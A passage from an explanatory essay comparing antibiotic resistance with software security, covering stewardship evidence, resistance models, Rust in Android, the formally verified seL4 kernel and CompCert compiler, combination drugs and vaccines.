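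More money could pay for trials and keep companies like Achaogen in business, and Britain is trying subscriptions that don't depend on how much of a drug its hospitals use. But money alone wouldn't produce a molecule that gets through the outer membrane, or one that bacteria can't easily become resistant to. A developer may withdraw a drug because it failed in patients or because the money ran out, so it isn't clear from the ten withdrawals whether money or science is the greater limit.

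### Antibiotics found with AI

So far, AI has mainly helped find molecules. In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a neural network on chemicals they had tested against *E. coli*, then used it to search for others that might work. The search identified halicin, which a company had once developed as a diabetes drug. Halicin killed several resistant species in the laboratory and treated infections in mice. In 2025 MIT researchers used AI to design new molecules, and two worked in mice, one against gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA.

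These compounds are still far from being used in patients. With 232 products already in preclinical development, a lack of candidates is probably not the main bottleneck. If companies can afford only a few new trials a year, doubling the number of candidates would mostly lengthen the queue, as faster bug-finding did for software maintainers.

AI would help more if it found better antibiotic candidates. A candidate that gets into Gram-negative bacteria and rarely provokes resistance would be worth more than dozens of ordinary ones. Developers could run experiments like Daruka's on AI-designed molecules before spending money on human trials, and drop those to which bacteria quickly become resistant.

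### Is resistance outpacing discovery?

Express Pharma's *AMR Benchmark 2026* (2026) reports that drug-resistant infections directly cause more than a million deaths a year and contribute to over four million. It projects that these annual figures will rise to nearly two million and more than eight million by 2050. The figures match those of the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project. The smaller figure in each pair is an estimate of the deaths that would have been avoided if the usual drugs had worked against the same infections. The larger one also includes people with resistant infections who might have died anyway.

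*Global Report Warns of Major Antibiotic Access Gaps in Africa* (Sabiiti, 2026) gives corresponding estimates of roughly 250,000 and 1.05 million for the WHO African Region in 2019. New drugs often arrive late in poorer countries, so some patients there lack drugs that would still work.

About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant in 2023, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). Bacteria that resist one drug may still respond to another, although the Latvian article's headline calls these infections incurable. The one-in-six figure may overstate resistance among infections in general, since doctors are more likely to send samples for testing when patients are very ill or their first treatment has failed. Only 36% of countries say they have a national reference laboratory equipped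 for such tests.

The table shows estimated bloodstream infections per 100,000 people in the EU, for particular bacteria over time. The estimates come from UA.News' *Frequency of antibiotic-resistant infections increased in the EU in 2025*. The *Klebsiella* target comes from *Antimicrobial resistance EU annual epidemiological report 2024* by ECDC, the EU's disease control agency.

| Bacteria | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2019 to 2025 | Target for 2030 |
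|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA | 4.50 | 4.56 | −19% | 4.79 |
| *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins | 11.08 | 12.13 | +16.4% | 9.38 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resistant to carbapenems | 3.50 | 3.75 | +72% | 2.07 |

Resistant *Klebsiella* infections grew by an average of about 9.5% a year, while MRSA is already below its target despite a recent increase. Bloodstream infections with resistant *Acinetobacter*, another hospital bacterium, have almost halved in Europe since 2021, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026). But rates were unusually high in 2021, during the pandemic, so some of that fall may only be a return to normal.

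Averages also don't show the large differences between countries. In 2024 the rate for resistant *Klebsiella* ranged from 0.02 per 100,000 in one EU country to 20.31 in another. Libnanews' *Antibioresistance* (2026) notes that the surveillance covers only bacteria from blood and the fluid around the brain and spine, and doesn't directly measure whether treatment worked.

Claudia Martínez of the Access to Medicine Foundation told Peseckytė that there was not enough research to offset the pace of resistance. That fairly describes *Klebsiella*, but the number of new drugs alone doesn't explain why it did so much worse than the others. Of the 16 traditional antibiotics approved since 2017, WHO rates five as active against carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales, which include *Klebsiella*, but only two against carbapenem-resistant *Acinetobacter* and one against carbapenem-resistant *Pseudomonas*.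 *Klebsiella* infections rose even though there were more new drugs to treat them, but two of the five don't work against strains with certain enzymes.

A new drug can save a patient without stopping the bacteria from spreading to others. Stricter hospital hygiene helped reduce MRSA, but Christian Giske of ECDC doubts that the same measures will be enough for *Klebsiella*. According to Știrile ProTV's *O bacterie rezistentă la antibiotice se răspândește în spitalele din Europa*, patients can carry large numbers of these bacteria in the gut, where they live, and missing even a very small surface during cleaning can help them spread.

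## Slowing resistance by using antibiotics less

Stewardship means rules and practices that limit antibiotic use so that the drugs keep working. It slows the spread of resistance, whereas software vendors and drug companies try to release patches and find new compounds faster. A resistant strain outcompetes other strains mainly while people are using the drug, so each course that doctors avoid prescribing leaves it less opportunity to spread.

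### How fast resistance rises and falls

Let $p$ be the share of bacteria that resist a drug. The odds of resistance are $p/(1-p)$, so a share of 50% means odds of 1 and a share of 20% means odds of 0.25. Selection changes the logarithm of these odds by about the same amount in every generation of bacteria. When the drug is present, the log-odds rise by its selective advantage, $s$. When the drug is absent, they fall by the fitness cost, $c$, which is the growth disadvantage of resistant bacteria without the drug. If bacteria meet the drug in a fraction $u$ of generations, the average change per generation is

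$$us-(1-u)c$$

Suppose the advantage is 10% and the drug is always present. Resistance then spreads from one bacterium in a million to half of them in about 140 generations. It stays below 1% for about the first 90, so a hospital would see little sign of it. If everyone then stops using the drug and the fitness cost is 1%, resistance takes about 460 generations to fall from half to 1%.

The table uses the same advantage and cost with different amounts of drug use.

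| Share of generations with the drug | Change in log-odds per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.100 | from one in a million to half in about 140 generations |
| 40% | +0.034 | the same rise in about 410 |
| 20% | +0.012 | the same rise in about 1,150 |
| 9% | about 0 | almost no change |
| 5% | −0.0045 | from half to 1% in about 1,020 |
| 0% | −0.010 | from half to 1% in about 460 |

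Cutting use from 40% to 20% nearly triples the drug's useful life, even though resistance keeps rising. A stewardship programme can therefore do a lot of good even if resistance never falls.

A fall in resistance only partly restores the drug's usefulness. If resistance drops to 1% and doctors resume constant use, it returns to 50% in about 46 generations, a third of the original time. Real bacteria also move between patients, farms and countries, and biologists rarely know in advance how much resistance will harm bacteria when the drug is absent.

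### Where resistance fell

Use of the antibiotic erythromycin tripled in Finland during the 1980s. Resistance to it in group A streptococci, which cause strep throat, rose from 5% to 13% between 1988 and 1990, according to *Erythromycin Resistance in Group A Strep*. National guidelines then asked doctors to prescribe fewer macrolides, the class that includes erythromycin. Seppala, Klaukka and colleagues (1997), in *The Effect of Changes in the Consumption of Macrolide Antibiotics on Erythromycin Resistance*, tracked resistance in 39,247 throat and pus samples. Macrolide use fell from 2.40 daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants in 1991 to 1.38 in 1992 and stayed near that level. Resistance fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996.

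Resistance peaked at 19% in 1993, a year after the drop in use, according to *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026), a review of cases in which resistance declined. The Finnish study had no comparison country, and resistance in these bacteria can change for other reasons. *Decline in macrolide resistance rates among Streptococcus pyogenes causing pharyngitis in children* reports that resistance fell in Italy while macrolide use was stable, and cites a rise in Slovenia while use was falling. Strains of streptococci naturally become more and less common, and resistance does little to reduce the fitness of some strains.

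The evidence from English hospitals is better. *Clostridium difficile* is a gut bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics have killed its competitors. Infections in England fell by roughly 80% after 2006. In 2007 the government told hospitals to use less of the fluoroquinolones, such as ciprofloxacin, and of several other drugs. But it also told them to improve infection control, so either measure could have caused the fall.

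In *Effects of control interventions on Clostridium difficile infection in England*, Dingle, Didelot and colleagues (2017) separated the effects of infection control and antibiotic use by comparing strains that resist fluoroquinolones with strains that don't. Better cleaning and isolation should reduce the spread of both, while using fewer fluoroquinolones should mainly reduce the resistant strains. The researchers sequenced the DNA of more than 4,000 samples. In Oxfordshire, resistant strains caused about 67% of infections in September 2006 and about 3% in February 2013. Infections with resistant strains roughly halved every year, while infections with susceptible strains did not change. The results in Leeds were similar.

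If resistant strains cause 67 of every 100 infections and nearly disappear while the other 33 infections continue, the total falls by about two-thirds. So the loss of resistant strains could explain most of a decline as large as England's. Meanwhile, total antibiotic prescribing outside hospitals was rising by 4.4% a year, which suggests that the choice of drug mattered more than the total amount.

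The study was observational, and infection control might have worked better against resistant strains if they spread mostly inside hospitals. But resistant infections caught from other people also declined among patients with no hospital contact. It is harder to explain why the resistant strains kept disappearing after Oxfordshire's hospitals began using more fluoroquinolones again in 2010.

Pennings found a similar pattern across Europe for *E. coli* and quinolones, the wider class of drugs. From 2011 to 2021, use and resistance moved in the same direction in 18 of 19 countries, the exception being Sweden. Resistance to the malaria drug chloroquine fell from nearly 100% to zero in large parts of southern Africa over ten years or more after countries stopped using it. In Vietnam, resistance to another malaria drug, piperaquine, fell from over 80% to near zero in a year and a half, probably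 because resistance to piperaquine harms the parasite much more.

### What hospital programmes achieve

Most stewardship programmes are less drastic than a national restriction. A specialist may review prescriptions and give doctors feedback, or a hospital may require approval for certain drugs. *Effect of antibiotic stewardship on the incidence of infection and colonisation with antibiotic-resistant bacteria* (Baur, Gladstone and colleagues, 2017) combined 32 studies of such programmes from 20 countries. After the programmes began, the number of patients per day of hospital care who were infected with or carrying resistant bacteria fell by 51% for multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria and 37% for MRSA. *C. difficile* infections fell by 32%. The programmes had no clear effect on vancomycin-resistant enterococci or quinolone-resistant Gram-negative bacteria.

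These figures are probably too favourable. More than half the studies compared a hospital before and after the programme, so their estimates of its effect would include any decline that was already under way. A hospital may also start a programme because of an unusually bad outbreak, which would have faded anyway. Interrupted time-series studies measure resistance many times before and after the programme starts, so they can allow for existing trends.

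| Study design in Baur and colleagues' analysis | Studies | Average change in resistant cases | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 18 | −34% | −46% to −19% |
| Cohort | 7 | −21% | −39% to +2% |
| Interrupted time series | 6 | +20% | −3% to +50% |

Six studies are too few to show that stewardship fails, but most of the benefit appears in studies with the weakest design. Resistance fell by 66% in programmes that included hand hygiene and by 17% in the others, so hand hygiene may explain some of the reduction.

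Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reached a more cautious conclusion the same year. Its review, *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics* (2017), covered 221 studies, including 58 randomised trials. Programmes raised the share of patients treated according to hospital policy from 43% to 58% and shortened treatment from 11 days to about nine. The death rate was 11% with or without a programme, so hospitals can clearly use fewer antibiotics without more patients dying. In the typical study, resistant Gram-negative bacteria fell by 13%, but the middle half of the results ranged from a 35% fall to a 25% rise. Cochrane rated the evidence on resistance as very uncertain.

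### Resistance that stayed

British doctors cut their prescriptions of sulphonamides, one of the oldest classes of antibiotic, by about 98% between 1991 and 1999. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK despite national prescribing restriction* (Enne, Livermore and colleagues, 2001) compared more than 350 *E. coli* samples from each of those years at the Royal London Hospital. The resistant share was 39.7% in 1991 and 46.0% in 1999. The rise could be due to chance, but there was certainly no large fall. *Resistance among Escherichia coli to sulphonamides and other antimicrobials now little used in man* (Bean, Livermore and colleagues, 2005) repeated the test in 2004 and found that 45.5% of samples were resistant.

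The next table compares this with the successes and adds two farm drug bans that Pennings describes. Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995 because its use in animals was linked to resistant bacteria in people, and China banned colistin, a drug commonly given to pigs, in 2017. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Case | Resistant share | Period | Average yearly change in the odds of resistance |
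|---|---|---|---|
| Avoparcin, Danish chickens | about 75% to 20% | 2 years | about −70% |
| Colistin, Chinese pigs | nearly 50% to under 5% | 3 years | about −60% |
| Fluoroquinolones, *C. difficile* in Oxfordshire | 67% to 3% | 6.4 years | −48% |
| Macrolides, streptococci in Finland | 16.5% to 8.6% | 4 years | −17% |
| Sulphonamides, *E. coli* in London | 39.7% to 46.0% | 8 years | +3% |

The size of the cut in use explains only part of the difference. Finland cut macrolide use by about 43% and saw resistance fall, while Britain cut sulphonamides by 98% and did not. (In China, resistance was already falling before the ban, for unknown reasons.)

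One explanation is that sulphonamide resistance barely slows the bacteria's growth. If resistance doesn't slow growth at all, the formula gives no decline even if nobody uses the drug. Compensatory mutations can also restore a resistant strain's growth over time without removing its resistance. If such a mutation cuts the growth disadvantage from 1% to 0.1%, the resistant share takes 4,600 generations instead of 460 to fall from half to 1%.

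Another explanation is that bacteria often carry several resistance genes together. Bean, Livermore and Hall (2009), in *Plasmids imparting sulfonamide resistance in Escherichia coli*, examined 38 plasmids, small loops of DNA that many bacteria can pass to one another. All 38 had the most common sulphonamide resistance gene, and 82% of them also carried resistance to ampicillin, 74% to streptomycin and 45% to trimethoprim. Taking ampicillin therefore also selects for sulphonamide resistance. In the example above, if the plasmid gives bacteria a 1% disadvantage without ampicillin and a 10% advantage with it, sulphonamide resistance will rise whenever bacteria meet ampicillin in more than 9% of generations, even if nobody takes a sulphonamide again.

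The same problem may be developing with macrolide resistance. *Antimicrobial Drug Use and Macrolide-Resistant Streptococcus pyogenes, Belgium* reports that the share of streptococci resistant to macrolides fell from 13.5% to 3.3% between 1999 and 2006. But the strain that later became the most common among the remaining resistant streptococci nearly always carried a gene for tetracycline resistance too.

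Continued use on farms, or resistant bacteria arriving from places that still use the drug, could also keep resistance high. Pennings adds that researchers may not publish failed attempts to reverse resistance, so the known cases could make it look easier than it is. In one Swedish county, doctors cut trimethoprim use by about 85% for two years, but resistance fell only slightly there and rose slightly in a neighbouring county. Disuse sometimes works for one drug where it has failed for another. Between 1999 and 2004, resistance to chloramphenicol and kanamycin declined at the same London hospital where sulphonamide resistance persisted.

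### Taking turns with drugs

Since the 1980s, some doctors have hoped to keep antibiotics effective by rotating them. In cycling, a hospital unit uses one drug as the first choice for all patients for a set period, then switches to another so that resistance to the first can decline, as CIDRAP's *Antibiotic cycling, mixing don't affect resistance, study says* (2018) explains. In mixing, doctors switch drugs with each new course of treatment, so the unit uses several at once.

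*The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance in intensive care units* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2018) compared cycling with mixing in a randomised trial in eight European intensive care units. Each unit used one strategy and then the other, with cycling periods of six weeks. Cycling did not reduce deaths or the share of patients carrying resistant Gram-negative bacteria, according to *Antibiotic cycling is not useful for reducing antibiotic resistant gram negative pathogens* (Watkins, 2018). An earlier study of 969 patients in one unit, *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use*, found that 19.3% acquired resistant microbes under mixing and 15.4% under cycling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Baur and colleagues found a large benefit from cycling, but in only three studies.

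The log-odds formula may explain why the order makes so little difference. If a unit uses each of two drugs half the time, the bacteria are exposed to each drug for half their generations, whether the unit switches drugs with each patient or each month. If resistance gives a 10% advantage when the drug is present and a 1% disadvantage when it is absent, the log-odds of resistance to each drug rise by an average of 0.045 per generation on either schedule. Resting a drug for six weeks reverses only a small part of the selection from the previous six weeks.

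Treating each patient with more drugs, from several classes at once, has slowed resistance better, at least in HIV. In the early 1990s, patients took one to three drugs of the same class, and the virus nearly always became resistant. Resistance became much less common after doctors began combining different classes in the mid-1990s.

### Long and short courses

Doctors have traditionally told patients to finish a course of antibiotics even if they feel better, in case the surviving bacteria become resistant. Evidence from tuberculosis supports this advice. Treatment takes months, and interrupting it can lead to resistance because the bacteria multiply again and produce new mutants. In the early 1990s, nearly 20% of New York City's tuberculosis cases were resistant to several drugs. The city paid for case workers to watch patients take their pills, expanding the programme from fewer than 50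 people in 1983 to more than 1,200 in 1994, and improved infection control in hospitals and jails. Resistant cases fell faster than other cases.

For many common infections, the argument for a shorter course is better. If ten bacteria in an infection already resist the drug, extra days of the same drug won't kill them. The drug also reaches harmless bacteria elsewhere in the body, which can become resistant and later cause an infection or pass on their resistance genes. Pennings cites a study in which 60 volunteers took ciprofloxacin, a quinolone, for five days. Resistant mutants took over populations of gut bacteria 61 times, and most of these takeovers had not reversed after ten weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the decline in quinolone resistance across whole countries. Perhaps resistance declines because people gradually pick up susceptible bacteria from others.

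The volunteers' results also show that a five-day course can leave lasting resistance, so avoiding an unnecessary course should help more than shortening it. Still, the trials Cochrane reviewed suggest hospitals can safely cut about two days from many courses. The two-day figure is an average across many kinds of infection, so it doesn't justify stopping tuberculosis treatment early or stopping any course just because the patient feels better.

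### Paying for a drug that doctors rarely use

Saving a new antibiotic for resistant infections protects the drug but can ruin its maker, as happened with plazomicin. Suppose a company needs £50 million a year from a new drug. If doctors reserve the drug for 5,000 patients a year, the company has to charge £10,000 each, and hospitals may avoid the drug even when a patient needs it. If the company charges £1,000 each, it has to persuade doctors to treat 50,000 patients, which speeds up resistance.

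A subscription avoids this conflict by paying the company a fixed amount each year, however much of the drug hospitals use. In 2022, England's NHS began paying for two antibiotics this way, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam, at up to £10 million a year each. The UK later opened the scheme to more drugs. If the company in the example received £10 million from Britain, it would still need £40 million from other countries. The proposed PASTEUR Act in the United States would fund much larger contracts, worth between $750 million and $3 billion per drug.

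With a subscription, the government takes on the risk that the drug turns out to be less useful than expected. It may keep paying for years after bacteria become resistant, unless the contract lets it reduce the fee. A fixed payment also gives the company no financial reason to provide the drug to extra patients, so the contract has to require a reliable supply.

### Patients who go without

Cutting antibiotic use does harm when doctors withhold the drugs from someone who needs them. Suppose 10,000 people see a doctor about a cough and 50 have a bacterial infection that requires antibiotics. Refusing antibiotics to everyone avoids 9,950 unnecessary courses but leaves those 50 people untreated. A quick test that identified the 50 would remove most of this conflict. In hospitals, Cochrane found some evidence that restrictive prescribing rules can delay treatment and damage trust between infection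 specialists and other doctors. Like the rules, advice and feedback improved prescribing, and they also made the rules more effective.

The finding that deaths did not rise comes from hospitals where doctors already had antibiotics and often used them badly. It doesn't show that reducing use is safe where many people can't get treatment. In some countries, pharmacies sell antibiotics for colds while people with pneumonia live too far from a clinic or can't afford the right drug. A higher price would cut total use there, but the poorest patients would lose access first. Better access would raise use and probably resistance, but it could still prevent many more deaths than the added resistance caused.

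Restricting antibiotics on farms avoids much of this dilemma. After Denmark banned avoparcin and China banned colistin for pigs, resistance in the animals' bacteria fell quickly, and no human patient had to go without treatment.

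## Defences that seldom need repair

Cutting antibiotic use slows resistance, but doctors may still eventually need a new drug. A few defences last much longer, because they make a whole class of fault impossible or because an opponent would need several unlikely changes at once to get past them.

### Memory errors and Rust

Programs keep their data in numbered memory locations. In C and C++, the languages used for most operating systems, the programmer has to make sure that a program reads and writes only the locations it should. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes for a name and then copies in 120 bytes from the internet. The last 20 overwrite whatever is stored next to the name. If the overwritten data controls which instruction runs next, the sender can take over the program. Another common memory error is to keep using a location after the program has given it up and stored something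 else there.

Rust, a newer language, prevents both. Its compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, rejects code unless it can establish that every reference points to data that still exists. It also adds checks that stop the finished program from reading or writing past the end of a block of memory. Programmers can mark a section of code as "unsafe" when they need to do something the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware.

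Around 2019, Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, or 76% of its total vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024, or 24% of the total, although most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

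Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life. People keep finding and fixing them, so code that nobody changes becomes safer. If the average vulnerability lasts $L$ years, the share left after $t$ years is $e^{-t/L}$. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Data from a study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4, which implies an average lifetime of about four years.

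Suppose programmers add 100 memory vulnerabilities a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average, so that the total settles at 250. If they then write all new code in Rust, about 34 will be left after five years, even if nobody rewrites any old code.

This seems to conflict with the Firefox study, which found most vulnerabilities in old code. But that study counted code as old once it was more than one six-week version behind, so much of its old code would be recent by Google's standard. More seriously, the half-life describes only vulnerabilities that people have found. Faults that existing tools miss can stay in old code for years, as Mozilla's AI search showed. Android's figures are good evidence that programmers now add fewer memory errors, but weaker evidence that the old code is nearly free of them.

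### How much safer Rust is

Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One fault is very little to base a rate on, but even five would have meant a thousandfold difference. People have also had less time to find faults in the Rust code. If the typical line is a year old and vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, about a third of the Rust vulnerabilities would have been found by now, so age could explain a factor of three in the difference.

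About 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is marked unsafe. If those lines were as faulty as C code, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests they contain fewer because the compiler still runs most of its checks on them and reviewers read them more closely.

The one vulnerability was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library, and Google fixed it before public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on phones with Android's default memory allocator anyway. The allocator puts an inaccessible area next to large blocks of memory, so the overflow crashed the program instead of overwriting other data.

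Rust does not seem to have slowed Google's programmers down. They rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of that size, and spent 25% less time reviewing Rust code. Many of the engineers wrote in both languages, although they may have used Rust for different kinds of work.

More than half of critical open-source projects still use memory-unsafe languages, according to a US government report cited by Cybersecurity Dive. Rust doesn't prevent mistakes unrelated to memory, such as forgetting to check a password. Android had about 70 such vulnerabilities in 2019 and about 114 in 2024, if its counts and percentages cover the same vulnerabilities.

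### An operating system kernel with a proof

A mathematical proof can rule out many more kinds of fault. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the machine, so any fault in it can do unlimited damage.

The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, then a more detailed version of it, then the C code. They proved that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed version allows. A computer checked every step. The C code therefore cannot do anything the abstract specification rules out, such as letting one program change another's data without permission. For some processors, the proof extends to the machine code.

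Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took 20.5, including nine spent on general tools that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. The kernel and proof together cost $362 per line of code, compared with the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 for a lower level of assurance.

Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the proof work on it began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

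Any later change to the kernel may require changes to the proof. A small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Adding interrupts and a new way of managing memory took several months of one person's work to design and write, but one and a half to two years to verify. Proof is therefore better suited to a small component that rarely changes than to a browser that replaces a tenth of its code every six weeks.

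According to seL4's own record, nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every category of unverified code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof assumes are correct. The proof also assumes the hardware works correctly, which Rowhammer shows is not always true. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover information that leaks through timing, so it can't rule out attacks like Spectre.

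The specification can also be wrong or incomplete, which is a risk for proofs about chips too. The seL4 developers still run tests, partly to check that the specification describes the behaviour they want.

### A compiler with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that if CompCert produces a translation, and the original program never does anything the language leaves undefined, the translation behaves as the original does. CompCert may refuse to translate a program, and a compiler that refused every program would also meet this guarantee. The proof doesn't show that the original program was any good.

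In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert along with ordinary compilers. They generated random C programs, ran each through several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They found more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

CompCert's wrong translations came from places the proof did not cover. Six bugs were in the unproved part that first reads the program. One made the compiler mistranslate a comparison with −1. Two other bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert used the number −44,432 in an instruction that allows nothing below −32,768, because the description omitted that limit. The next tool in the chain caught the error.

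CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. After six years of processor time testing the new version, Yang and colleagues had found no wrong translations. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, because the other compilers all had bugs in the parts that the proof covered in CompCert.

CompCert had taken four person-years of work by 2011, according to Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011), and about six by 2018, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. Its users also have to trust Coq, the program that checks the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug found in Coq each year. They think such a bug is very unlikely to let a faulty translation through by accident, because the mistake would also have to escape inspection and testing.

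The developers of a nuclear plant control system use CompCert but strictly avoid the features its proof doesn't cover, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026).

### Two drugs at once

Combination treatment doesn't make resistance impossible, but it can make it extremely unlikely. In the earlier example, each of a billion bacteria had a one in 100 million chance of resisting a drug, so about ten did. Suppose a second drug has the same odds and resistance to it arises independently. The chance that a bacterium resists both is

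$$10^{-8}\times10^{-8}=10^{-16}$$

If each patient carries a billion bacteria, only about one patient in ten million would have a bacterium that resists both drugs at the start of treatment.

The same two drugs can fail if the patient starts them one after the other, because the bacteria can then become resistant to each in turn. Suppose the patient takes only the first drug, and the ten bacteria that resist it multiply to a billion. About ten of that billion will also resist the second drug, so they can survive even if the doctor then adds it.

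The same thing can happen during combination treatment if the patient runs out of one drug, or if it doesn't reach part of the infection. If the patient caught a strain that already resists one drug, the other acts alone from the first day.

Kennedy and Read (2017) write in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* that combinations of drugs have improved treatment for tuberculosis and HIV, largely by preventing resistance from evolving inside patients who take all their drugs. When HIV patients take the drug zidovudine alone, the virus routinely becomes resistant.

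The odds of resistance to each drug can be multiplied only if the resistances are independent. One mutation can protect against several related drugs, which is probably why HIV became resistant to combinations from a single class. Bacteria can also gain several resistances at once by exchanging genes. Most of the sulphonamide-resistance plasmids from London also carried ampicillin resistance, so a bacterium could acquire both resistances in one step.

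### Why vaccines last longer than drugs

Within six years of penicillin's introduction, most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples in British hospitals were resistant to it. But most human vaccines still work decades after their introduction, and the smallpox vaccine eradicated the disease without the virus evolving resistance. Kennedy and Read attribute this contrast to two differences between drugs and vaccines.

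Vaccines act before an infection grows, whereas a patient usually takes a drug only after falling ill, when the body may already contain billions of microbes and some may have spread to other people. In monkeys, measles vaccination reduced the amount of virus at least a thousandfold. A smaller population contains fewer mutants, and those mutants have less chance of reaching another host. Even the drug zidovudine works better when taken early. Healthcare workers who took it without other drugs after exposure to HIV had about a fifth of the usual risk of infection.

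Vaccines also train the immune system to attack many parts of a microbe at once, which works like a combination of drugs. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin, and the set differs from person to person. A microbe that escapes one person's antibodies may therefore gain little advantage in the next person.

With the odds from the drug example, the expected number of fully resistant microbes depends on both differences.

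| Microbes present | One change needed | Two independent changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One billion | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| One million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 billion |

Microbes have escaped some vaccines. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, prevented illness but let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus evolved to overcome two generations of them. The hepatitis B vaccine prevents infection, but protection depends almost entirely on one target of nine amino acids, and any one of several mutations can let the virus escape. In farmed fish, the bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri* escaped a vaccine through a single mutation that removed several targets together. One type of pneumococcus escaped in a similar way, by taking genes from a type that the vaccine did not cover.

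Newer whooping cough vaccines contain only a few of the bacterium's proteins and may not prevent infection. After their introduction, strains without one of those proteins, pertactin, became more common in several countries.

Kennedy and Read already knew which vaccines had failed when they chose their explanation, so its fit with these cases is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The comparison may also favour vaccines because researchers have struggled to make them for microbes that change quickly. There are drugs for HIV but no vaccine, so its resistance counts only against drugs. But laboratory evidence supports the argument about targets. Measles virus can readily escape a single antibody, although it has never escaped the vaccine.

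In 2020, Kennedy and Read's *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* proposed using samples from vaccine trials to judge the risk of resistance before widespread use. Manufacturers have since had to update the vaccines as the virus changed, though immunity from infection also favoured new variants.

### When such defences are possible

All these defences work best when they act early. Rust's compiler rejects most memory errors before the program runs, and the seL4 team can check a change before releasing it. Adding a second drug after the first has failed is much less effective than starting with both.

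If an opponent can overcome a defence, it helps if doing so takes several independent changes. The overflow in CrabbyAVIF got past Rust's checks, but an attacker would also have needed a way around the memory allocator. Engineers can easily overestimate independence. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Similarly, adding a tenth target to a vaccine does little good if one mutation removes all ten.

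Designers also have to know what they are guarding against. Programmers had decades of experience with memory errors before Rust, and vaccine developers usually start with a microbe that has already made people ill. The seL4 team proved in 2009 that their kernel met its specification, but they could not have set out to rule out Spectre specifically, because it was not yet known.

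## Static faults, evolving bacteria and intelligent attackers

How much another barrier helps depends on the opponent. Two drugs taken together work well against bacteria because hardly any cell resists both, so the second drug multiplies the difficulty. But a burglar can pick two locks one at a time, so the second lock only adds to the difficulty.

The table compares a static fault, such as the missing entries in the Pentium's lookup table, with a population of bacteria or insects and with a deliberate attacker.

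| | Static fault | Evolving population | Intelligent attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in response to the defence | No | Yes, over generations | Yes, sometimes within hours |
| Looks ahead | No | No | Yes |
| Searches in parallel | No | Yes, with every new cell or insect | Yes, if he can pay for helpers or machines |
| Pays a cost to adapt | No | Often, in slower growth or fewer offspring | Yes, in time, money and risk of arrest |
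| Can read the fix | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to threats | No | No | Sometimes |

Testing and wide use can expose a static fault, and removing the fault ends the problem. Countering evolving bacteria requires reducing selection pressure and using several barriers at once, because a mutant that gets past only one barrier dies. An intelligent attacker can prepare several steps before using any of them, wait for a good moment, or pick an easier target. But the attacker has a limited budget and a goal, so a defender can also try to make the attack not worthwhile.

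Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, writes that reliable software has to cope with random errors, or "Murphy's computer", while security engineers face what Anderson and Roger Needham called "Satan's computer".

### Arms races

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, in the fossil record, the probability of extinction within a group stays roughly constant over time. He proposed that species keep adapting to one another, so none becomes safer in the long run. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Software differs in that a program does become safer over time if people change it only to repair it.

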